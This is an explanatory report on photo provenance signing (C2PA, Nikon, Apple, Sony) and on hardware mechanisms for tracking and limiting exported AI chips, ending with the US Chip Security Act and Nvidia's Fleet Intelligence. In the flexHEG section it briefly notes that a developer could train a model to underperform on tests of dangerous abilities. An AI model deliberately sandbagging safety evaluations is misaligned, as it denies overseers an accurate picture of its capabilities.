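The bigger problem was that the available verification tools didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, even though C2PA's software included code to do so. Horshack's fakes failed when he forced the check but still passed with the default settings. He asked the developers of c2patool, one of the standard tools, to turn the check on by default. Microsoft's sample settings for laptop attestation had the same weakness, but an administrator could fix it for a whole company.

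High-definition disc players had to process revocation data because they needed it to unlock the film. But software that displays a photograph can skip the check for revoked certificates, and the picture looks the same.

heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that Nikon also switched off its own online checking for all its cameras, not just the Z6 III. The column judges that the fault probably led to few fake photographs, because hardly anyone used the system. It suggests that C2PA's members test each other's new camera software for such gaps, even if that delays a launch.

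In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. According to Stout, it had not returned by 2 December. It had run for nine days and then been off for almost fifteen months. Nikon hasn't explained publicly why the repair is taking so long. A camera maker loses few sales by leaving such a feature off, so it has little reason to hurry and risk a second embarrassment.

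### Apple moves the signature into the sensor

Apple (2026) introduced a design in September that would have prevented Nikon's mistake. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, describes it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026):

1. The sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera generates its own key in the factory and never releases the secret half. Apple certifies the public half.
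2. When the owner chooses Reference mode, the camera restarts in a state in which the sensor doesn't process the picture at all. The sensor signs the raw data, together with an earliest possible time of capture, before any other part of the phone can touch it.
3. The phone's security chip signs the zoom, exposure and other details that come from software. A timestamp that sets the latest possible time follows soon afterwards.
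4. If the owner later wants to show the picture to someone, the phone sends the raw data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested servers. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor belongs in that phone. They then turn the data into a viewable image and sign it for Apple.

The owner has an ordinary photograph, which she can edit freely, and a reference image that she can't alter. Anyone who has both can see what she changed without trusting an editing program's account of the edits, but this works only if she shares the reference image.

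Apple also has a software model that estimates whether the raw data looks like the output of a real sensor. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. Apple keeps the model secret to stop forgers from practising against it, so outsiders can't judge how often it would wrongly reject an honest owner's pictures.

Gregory, who helped write C2PA's guidance on possible harms and was briefed by Apple before the launch, calls Apple's design the most reliable approach to capture so far. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers were less enthusiastic, and some objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The design replaces a trust list of many companies with Apple alone, which makes the sensor, the phone and the server. That simplifies revocation, but nobody else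 can issue a reference image if Apple declines to.

Reference Image wasn't available in China at launch, which Apple attributed to regulatory requirements. iPhone owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

### A true photograph of a false scene

A perfect signature shows that light reached a sensor, but the light could have come from a screen displaying an AI-generated image. This was one of the developers' main objections to Apple's feature, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud check looks for photographed screens.

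Sony addresses the problem of photographed screens most directly. Its cameras record depth information along with the picture, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* presents this as a way to distinguish a real subject from a flat image on a screen, though Stout adds that the system may not be able to tell them apart in some conditions.

The *heise online* column argues that photographed screens are a smaller threat than people think. Few will believe an unknown man in a small German town who publishes a picture of the US president that he took from his monitor. If a well-known agency photographer publishes one taken outside the White House, her name and the recorded time and place support it. This argument works for professionals with reputations but much less well for a stranger who happens to film a police shooting, and strangers' pictures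 most need support from the camera.

Depth data doesn't reveal whether a scene was staged or a caption is false. A photograph of a real explosion is still a real photograph when someone publishes it with the wrong city's name. Sony states that its service "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the agency's Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, likewise treats credentials as a signer's claims that readers can weigh, not a test of truth.

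### Signatures that identify the photographer

Photographers who document abuses may need people to believe a picture without finding out who took it. Bray found that the credentials on his Leica photograph included the camera's serial number. If a photographer publishes one picture under her own name and another anonymously, a matching serial number links the anonymous picture to her. The Pixel 10's credentials identify the device only as "Pixel camera".

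Apple went further by putting the same signature on every reference image, so a published picture doesn't reveal which phone took it. As with the TPM's anonymous attestation, someone still needs enough information to revoke a bad device, and in Apple's system, Apple keeps that information. Gregory credits the company for not tying trust in the image to the photographer's identity. Sony lets photographers choose which details appear in a report, but some are compulsory. Stout lists the issuer's identity among the details a report shows.

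The NSA and its partners advise people not to distrust a picture merely because it has no credentials, since the photographer may have removed them for privacy or may own a camera that can't add them. They also foresee that the public may distrust such pictures anyway if most pictures come to have credentials. People would then be less likely to believe a witness who removed the credentials for her own safety.

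This advice also limits how far adoption can go. A game can require a TPM because nearly all its players can get one working, but a newspaper that rejected unsigned pictures could not use most of the world's photographs, including some of the most important.

### What news agencies gain

Schoen's Owner Override would defeat the purpose of a signing camera, because it would let a photographer sign whatever she liked. News photographers accept cameras without an override because they want other people to believe them, which is also why Signal accepted SGX on its servers. The demand for proof predates generative AI. Gregory writes that WITNESS began building its own capture tools fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. WITNESS approached the big technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but it was too early.

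Unlike the general public, an agency can choose its photographers' cameras, check each picture as it arrives and keep the records in its own system, so it doesn't need millions of readers to have the right software. A company checking its own laptops is in a similar position.

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a prototype that the Stanford-based laboratory built with Canon and Reuters. The camera signed each picture, and the newsroom's software then recorded every change, from a new caption to a crop, on a public ledger. Tracking edits matters because picture editors routinely crop and brighten genuine photographs. The laboratory says the signing should happen inside the camera because earlier systems paired the camera with a phone, which in conflict zones meant lost Wi-Fi connections, flat batteries and one more device to manage.

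Canon says that Reuters tested the two supported cameras before the paid service launched and found that they produced the records reliably. That result is useful to an agency deciding whether to buy the service, but it doesn't show whether the records have caught any fakes or saved editors time. No agency seems to have published figures on either.

The agencies have also teamed up with different manufacturers. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* lists Sony's work with the Associated Press, Canon's with Reuters and Nikon's with Agence France-Presse, and warns that separate solutions could undermine the common standard. An agency that takes pictures from hundreds of freelancers needs authentication to work across all their camera brands. When Nikon suspended its service, its users couldn't switch to Canon's without buying new cameras and lenses.

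### Credentials that disappear on the way to the reader

Outside newsrooms, people usually see signed photographs on social networks, which often shrink the picture and drop the attached records. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight large platforms, several of whose owners belonged to C2PA. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. The test used a single AI-generated video and no signed photographs, but a platform that discards the video's credentials is unlikely to show a photograph's.

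The NSA and its partners recommend backing up the attached record in two ways. The publisher can hide a watermark in the picture, or store a fingerprint of it in a database, so that someone who finds a copy without its credentials can recover them. Nikon announced in January 2024 that it was developing such a watermark with Agence France-Presse, but *heise online* reported after the suspension that Nikon had given no timetable. Sony avoids the platforms' handling of files by publishing its reports as web pages, which the photographer links to next to the picture. The link only helps readers who click on it, and anyone can copy the picture without it.

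Platforms have little to gain from keeping signatures and displaying credentials. A social network has more pictures than it can show and doesn't lose users when it removes a signature. Displaying credentials costs money, invites complaints about wrong labels and may discourage people from sharing.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

European law mainly addresses the companies that make artificial pictures. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The Act as passed set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, the same date the NSA and its partners give. The Act doesn't require cameras to sign real photographs, but marked fakes and signed photographs can both use the C2PA format, so the marking rule may lead more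 companies to build software that reads it.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, covers more of the route from the camera to the reader. From August 2026, large providers of generative AI must embed hidden disclosures in their output. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance information that comes with a picture, if it follows a widely adopted standard, and may not knowingly remove it. From January 2028, new camera and phone models sold in the state must have an option to record where a picture came from, turned on by default, as far as is technically feasible.

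The camera rule resembles Microsoft's requirement for TPMs in new PCs. It could put working signatures in almost every new phone and camera within a few years without any photographer asking for them. The platform rule matters more, because it applies to the companies that have been discarding the signatures. If they comply, people may regularly see credentials without having to look for them, though platforms can still show pictures that have none.

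## 2023–2026: The mechanisms proposed for AI chips

AI chips are a harder case because many of their owners, unlike news photographers, don't want to prove anything to strangers, and smugglers have a reason to lie. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) for these chips. A HEM is a function in or around an AI chip that verifies or restricts where the chip is or what its owner does with it.

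### What governments want to know

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has no reliable way to follow a chip after the first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, relies on trade and licensing records, tips, intelligence and some visits to buyers. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that factories outside the United States make the chips. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, he said, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

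*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some of the routes chips take into China, including purchases by universities. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

According to one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates in two ways, using evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of dealers reselling them in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other. But both rely on cases that somebody uncovered, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling those represent. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony,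 Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 senators were still asking Nvidia's chief executive how its chips might have reached China, and in what numbers.

Governments may also want to know what the chips are computing, especially if they ever agree to limit the most dangerous AI. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings can't reliably prove anything about it to another country. Computing power is easier to check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects from a handful of companies, whereas people can copy data and algorithms freely.

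Two American think tanks published influential proposals in early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggested that a secure module on each chip could attest to the chip's work. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* proposed licences and limits on connecting chips. RAND described such mechanisms as "a complement to, but not a substitute for all, export controls" (quoted by EA Crux Project).

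That April, a critical blog post (struct, 2024) likened both plans to DRM. The comparison is fair by Schoen's test, since an Owner Override would defeat almost any of these mechanisms. But honest owners could also benefit from them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators might have less reason to extend export bans to more countries if they could check where chips ended up. CNAS (2024) discusses making export licences conditional on such mechanisms.

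How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. The CNAS report distinguished chip owners who would spend little on cheating and are very afraid of being caught, owners who would spend heavily but still want to hide it, and owners who don't care whether they are caught. A cloud company with American customers probably belongs in the first group, while a government that has decided to break a treaty belongs in the last.

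### How far away a chip can be

The least ambitious design only finds out roughly where a chip is. It uses landmark servers, which are computers at known locations:

1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Because the signal has to reach the chip and return, a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 100*t* km from the server. For example, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore after 12 milliseconds is at most 1,200 km away, so it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km from Singapore.

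The chip is probably much closer than 1,200 km, because indirect cable routes, routers and signing all delay the reply. These delays loosen the limit but don't invalidate it. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

An owner who deliberately delays the reply only makes the circle bigger. A reply after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 km of Singapore, which no longer rules out southern China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat any chip they can't rule out as if it were somewhere forbidden. That would stop smugglers from escaping scrutiny by delaying replies, but it would also cast suspicion on honest owners with bad connections.

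Replying early doesn't work either, because the chip can't sign a nonce it hasn't received. Using a decoy computer in Singapore to forward the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen also fails, because the round trip between the two cities adds to the response time.

A faster connection is more of a problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a cheat could avoid the internet's usual detours by renting a private line or using a satellite link. This could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays. The signal can't beat the 100*t* limit while it stays in fibre, but radio signals travel through air and space at about 300 km per millisecond. The limit for any kind of link is therefore 150*t*, or 1,800 km for the 12-millisecond reply, which still narrowly excludes Hainan.

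The calculation locates the machine that holds the key. If the owner extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen and loads it onto a computer in Singapore, that computer will answer every nonce promptly and correctly. TEE.fail showed that people who possess a server can extract attestation keys cheaply, at least from Intel's processors. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each AI chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but a real system might have to tell millions of chips apart.

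### Location checks that already run

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made an early case for verifying a chip's location by timing its replies. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake. Brass and Aarne thought the timing method could be implemented on chips in the near future with software alone, and IAPS estimated that setting up such a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

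Researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia has also written its own version, which times messages to the company's servers and uses the chips' confidential computing features, The Decoder reports. Nvidia first offered it as an option, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States to use its checking software (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). These methods work on existing chips, but a key that the chip's owner can't extract with laboratory equipment would probably require new silicon.

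Timing checks have gaps even when nobody fakes a reply. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers can divert them, because a chip has to be running and online to reply. Some data centres also stay off the internet for security, so their chips can't reply either. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that location doesn't show who is using a chip, since one in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

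### CSET's assessment

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined whether location checks are worth requiring. They compared visits by inspectors, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or response times. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only visits and response times met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

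The researchers compared the costs of the two remaining methods, visits and timing, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing, though this result depends on the assumptions built into the simulation. Timing also scales better, because a server can query another thousand chips far more easily than an inspector can visit them.

CSET calls the cost of a timing system "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's estimate. The systems differ, since CSET's would include physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and someone would have to keep a record of each chip's expected location.

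Feldgoise and his colleagues expect location checks to have two benefits. A chip that turns up in the wrong place, or can't show that it's in the right one, gives investigators a lead. Smugglers also have to spend money on evading the check, which may deter some of them, though Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how many. But the report also identifies "significant shortcomings" that limit the value of location checks and that others have paid too little attention to. It doesn't recommend that Congress require the checks.

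If policymakers do go ahead, CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose any method that meets the criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one or keep the choice open. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and reporting when it isn't there, even if the chip changes hands several times. Otherwise the duty might pass with the chip to a reseller who had smuggled it. The responsible body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

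CSET also recommends that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers, because a chip designer would be looking for evidence against its own customers. These recommendations deal with a problem that TPMs had for years, when millions of chips could attest but hardly anyone was responsible for checking the results.

### Licences that run out

A location check can reveal that a chip was smuggled, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would slow down or stop unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence from a regulator. This licence is a small signed file that the chip reads, and it is separate from the export licence that lets a company ship the chip.

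The chip contains a meter that counts its work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, proposes a simple version, and O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would resist obvious kinds of cheating. If *r* is the regulator's secret key, the signature on each licence is

σ = Sign(*r*, *device* ‖ *n* ‖ *c*)

where *device* is the chip's permanent identifier, *n* is the licence's number and *c* is the amount of work it allows. The signature stops owners from writing their own licences. The identifier stops them from using one licence on many chips, and the chip accepts only a higher *n* than the last, so nobody can use a licence twice.

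Petrie suggests measuring work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ in 90 days, so a licence for that many cycles would last a busy chip three months and an idle one longer.

The chip never has to go online, because someone can deliver the licence file on a memory stick. A smuggled chip would stop working without anyone having to find it, but so would an honest customer's chip if the regulator made a mistake or the regulator's government fell out with the customer's. Foreign buyers of licensed chips would have good reason to take seriously Anderson's joke about a button that turns off China's PCs.

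Part of this already exists in Intel On Demand, a scheme under which Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions on some of its server processors. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing AI chips within a year if they have certain fairly common security features, including secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The weak point is again the owner, who might tamper with the meter or with the circuit that slows the chip down. Protecting those parts from a skilled attacker will probably require new hardware.

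### Limits on joining chips together

A regulator may not mind a company having AI chips if the company can't combine enough of them to train a very powerful model. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them working together would take 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a US order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. A group of 256 would take about 31 years.

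The RAND report proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip exchanges data at high speed only with the others in its group and has a slow connection to everything else. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and refuses new connections once it reaches a limit that only the regulator can raise. This would make it easier to replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters.

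Both versions have a serious weakness. Groups of chips can train one model by working on different data and then sharing their averaged results, so someone evading the limit might need to tamper with only one chip in each group to link the groups. With groups of 256, that means about 390 chips instead of 100,000. For ordinary commercial reasons, developers are also getting better at training over slow connections between distant sites, and each improvement makes the limit less effective.

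No AI chip on sale enforces such a cap for a regulator. Some of the necessary technology is being built anyway because customers want confidential computing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, already encrypt the data they send each other. A regulator that controlled the encryption keys could in principle decide which chips can decrypt each other's data. Making that a limit the owner can't remove would take more work on the chips, and perhaps on the network equipment too.

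### Signed reports of training runs

A government could allow a large training run and ask the developer to prove what it did. Each chip would count its operations and sign the total, and the regulator would add up the totals. But a developer could hand over genuine reports from 20,000 chips and say nothing about another 20,000, so the regulator would also need to know which chips worked together.

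Counting doesn't distinguish training from other work, such as answering users' questions. O'Gara and colleagues explain that large training runs have recognisable patterns, including steady, heavy use of many chips. A cheat could disguise these patterns by adding pointless calculations or dividing the work among several cloud companies. More detailed reports might show that a developer had left out certain data or run a safety test. The checking program would run inside an enclave, so the regulator would learn the result without seeing the model.

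Customers can already get attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200, for instance through Intel's verification service, but these fall far short of a history of how somebody trained a model. A trustworthy history would need meters that the owner can't falsify, and nobody sells those yet.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post sympathetic to the idea, concludes that the biggest problem is auditing the hardware. A hospital can take Nvidia's word for what is inside a chip, but China would be unwise to do so in a treaty with the United States, as would the United States to take a Chinese manufacturer's word.

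Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate computing power, urged caution about all these mechanisms in a 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. He argued that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a guarantee about computing power isn't a guarantee about the resulting AI. He also stressed that the mechanisms have to withstand attacks by the people who own the hardware. A government that relaxed its other controls because it trusted the mechanisms could end up worse off if someone broke them.

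### A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal tries to meet both the owner's tools and the other country's distrust. David "davidad" Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, came up with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, set out an early version, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a fuller one:

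1. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can see all the data and instructions that go in or out, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves.
2. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and all their memory.
3. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device erases its secret keys. It may also blow a large number of microscopic fuses, which ruins the AI chip for good.
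4. The guarantee processor has to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or it stops the AI chip from working. The updates fix security flaws and can change the rules.

Because the memory is inside the enclosure, an attack like TEE.fail would first have to get past the break-in sensors. These sensors work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. The whole design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it, and all of them could monitor the factories.

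The guarantee processor could perform the functions of every mechanism described above. Whoever controls its rules, whether the chip's owner alone or a group of governments that have to agree, could make them as loose or as strict as they want. One rule might block training above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests during training. Petrie and colleagues admit that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and that preventing this remains a very difficult open problem.

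FlexHEG is still mostly a design on paper. Confidential computing supplies some of the encryption and attestation, but the guarantee processor and the enclosure would be new hardware, and Petrie and Aarne also consider changes to the AI chip itself. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. One practical difficulty is heat, because AI chips need powerful cooling and a sealed enclosure obstructs it. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a redesigned chip could take several years to reach production, while companies keep buying more chips without these mechanisms.

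Petrie and colleagues hoped that two existing pressures would attract funding for the early work: companies' wish to protect their models from theft, and US export rules. They pointed to rules from January 2025 that required strong security at some foreign data centres, but the US government withdrew those rules that May. Fear of theft is still a good reason to buy encryption, but a weaker reason to buy an enclosure that destroys the chip when its owner opens it.

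## May 2025 to December 2026: The dispute over tracking exported AI chips

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and House members from both parties followed with a matching bill. The act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. The sponsors said the technology already existed. Nvidia, which had the most chips to track, hadn't publicly confirmed that it did, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

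### Beijing summons Nvidia

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, its less powerful chip for the Chinese market. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, or hidden ways for outsiders to access it. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

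Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Reber argued that hackers would eventually find any such feature, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

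Reber's argument is strong against kill switches, because anyone who stole the right key could stop data centres worldwide. It is weaker against a location check, which doesn't let anyone read a chip's data or turn it off.

China's best argument is that buyers can't confirm that a location check is the only control in the chip. They have to take an American company's word for it while American politicians publicly ask that company for more control. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Beijing also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to encourage the suspicion whether or not it believed the allegation.

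### What the House committee approved

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill. Its main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that a company exports or moves within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

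The committee defined the mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure. Newsroom America lists the options as inspections of data centres, statements from companies, and signals that show where a chip is. The Commerce Department would need to choose only one, so it could carry out the law with inspectors and inventories, without relying on a secret key in any chip.

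That flexibility answers part of the industry's complaint about feasibility, since no one disputes that inspectors can count chips. It also means that passing the law wouldn't by itself lead anyone to adopt a hardware-rooted scheme.

The committee's version also gave the department more time, as Rehman's comparison with the original shows:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
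| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the study |

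If the president signed this version in December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, assumes that pressure from the chip industry produced the delays. The industry had a reasonable case for some delay, because six months is very little time to choose a method, write rules and get thousands of foreign customers to comply. But four years is long enough for several generations of AI chips to reach the market.

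The reporting rule is stricter than the rest. Companies would have to inform BIS, Commerce's export enforcement bureau, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location.

Under this rule, a smuggler couldn't escape attention just by unplugging a chip, since a chip that stopped responding would eventually lead to a report. But this works only if someone notices that the chip has stopped responding. The committee's version allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, although CSET considers it essential that someone be responsible for such records. Rehman would require Commerce to keep the record.

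Rehman also criticises the word "periodic" in the bill's description of on-site audits. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can bring in borrowed chips or remove incriminating equipment. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits at very short notice, and Commerce could write the same practice into its rules.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Eight months later Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

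Foster's account has limits. He wants the bill to pass, he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description. But Nvidia has since begun operating a location tool on a large number of chips, which supports his account.

The two statements also conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia's engineers could make a chip report its location without being able to guarantee that a determined owner won't fake the location. The trade group represents other companies too, which may not have built anything similar. "Infeasible" looks hard to defend after Nvidia's own work, but "untested" is still fair if it refers to whether the system catches smugglers.

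Opponents also have a good argument that every additional check burdens honest customers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) asked Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia, about new export rules. Rudometkin complained about "vilifying an entire region" and said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Tracking would add to that work, and foreign buyers who dislike American supervision may prefer a supplier that isn't subject to it.

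Supporters can answer that companies already face these burdens because the government can't easily tell honest buyers from smugglers. An automatic check could be less trouble than repeated inspections, and it might let the government approve sales it would otherwise block.

### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia announced its optional tool for customers, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It fitted the exception Reber had made that summer for software under the customer's control. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centres to look after their equipment. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling.

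According to a May 2026 Nvidia blog post quoted by Martin, Fleet Intelligence shows a customer all its AI chips around the world, monitors whether they are working properly, and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. Nvidia offers it as a free service and as an open-source project. Foreign customers can therefore examine some of what they are installing, which should reassure them more than a denial from Nvidia. They still can't inspect everything inside the chip.

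The tool estimates location by timing messages and using telemetry, the technical data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

### The software becomes a condition of business

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that, unlike Amazon, mainly rent out AI chips. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia had avoided discussing smuggling when it launched the software, but now described it as "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion".

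Nvidia was under much more pressure by then. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under US investigation for smuggling chips into China. By Martin's dates, Nvidia's president and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned around 12 November and the board reinstated him around 23 November, so some reports from mid-November describe him as having left. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

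The Commerce Department had also issued new rules that month. According to Martin, companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. That gives buyers there a reason to accept tracking. Rudometkin, despite his complaints, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if promising to do so helped his customers get approval.

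Nvidia's interests had changed too, because distrust among Chinese customers could now hurt it less than distrust among American senators. In the summer of 2025, it was trying to persuade Beijing that the H20 was safe to buy. By December 2026, it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

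Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says more than 100,000 chips already use the tool, but that figure is hard to interpret without a total. Epoch AI estimates that roughly four times as many advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

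The rule also covers only one kind of buyer. Bloomberg reported that thousands of chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which the rule would not have covered.

### How an owner could avoid the check

The simplest way to defeat Fleet Intelligence is to not run it. Suppose a cloud provider buys 10,000 chips, installs the software on 8,000 and sells the other 2,000 to a smuggler. The 8,000 will report their locations correctly. Nvidia or BIS would discover the missing 2,000 only by comparing those reports with sales records, which may not cover every resale.

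Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a provider that can't account for its existing ones. This would be a serious threat to a real cloud company, which needs each new generation of chips to keep its customers. It would matter much less to a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

A provider could also run the software and try to make it report a false location. Ordinary telemetry is the easiest to change because it comes from servers the provider controls. Signed attestations are harder to fake, but Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports them only on its two newest generations of AI chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 can produce attestations for confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence apparently doesn't use them. The same report says that well-resourced adversaries could make even a supported chip appear to be in a permitted location.

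Accuracy matters less for this purpose. Voltgrid News reports that CSET's best figure for the timing method's accuracy is about 20 miles. An error of that size can hide a move between neighbouring data centres, but not a move from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing.

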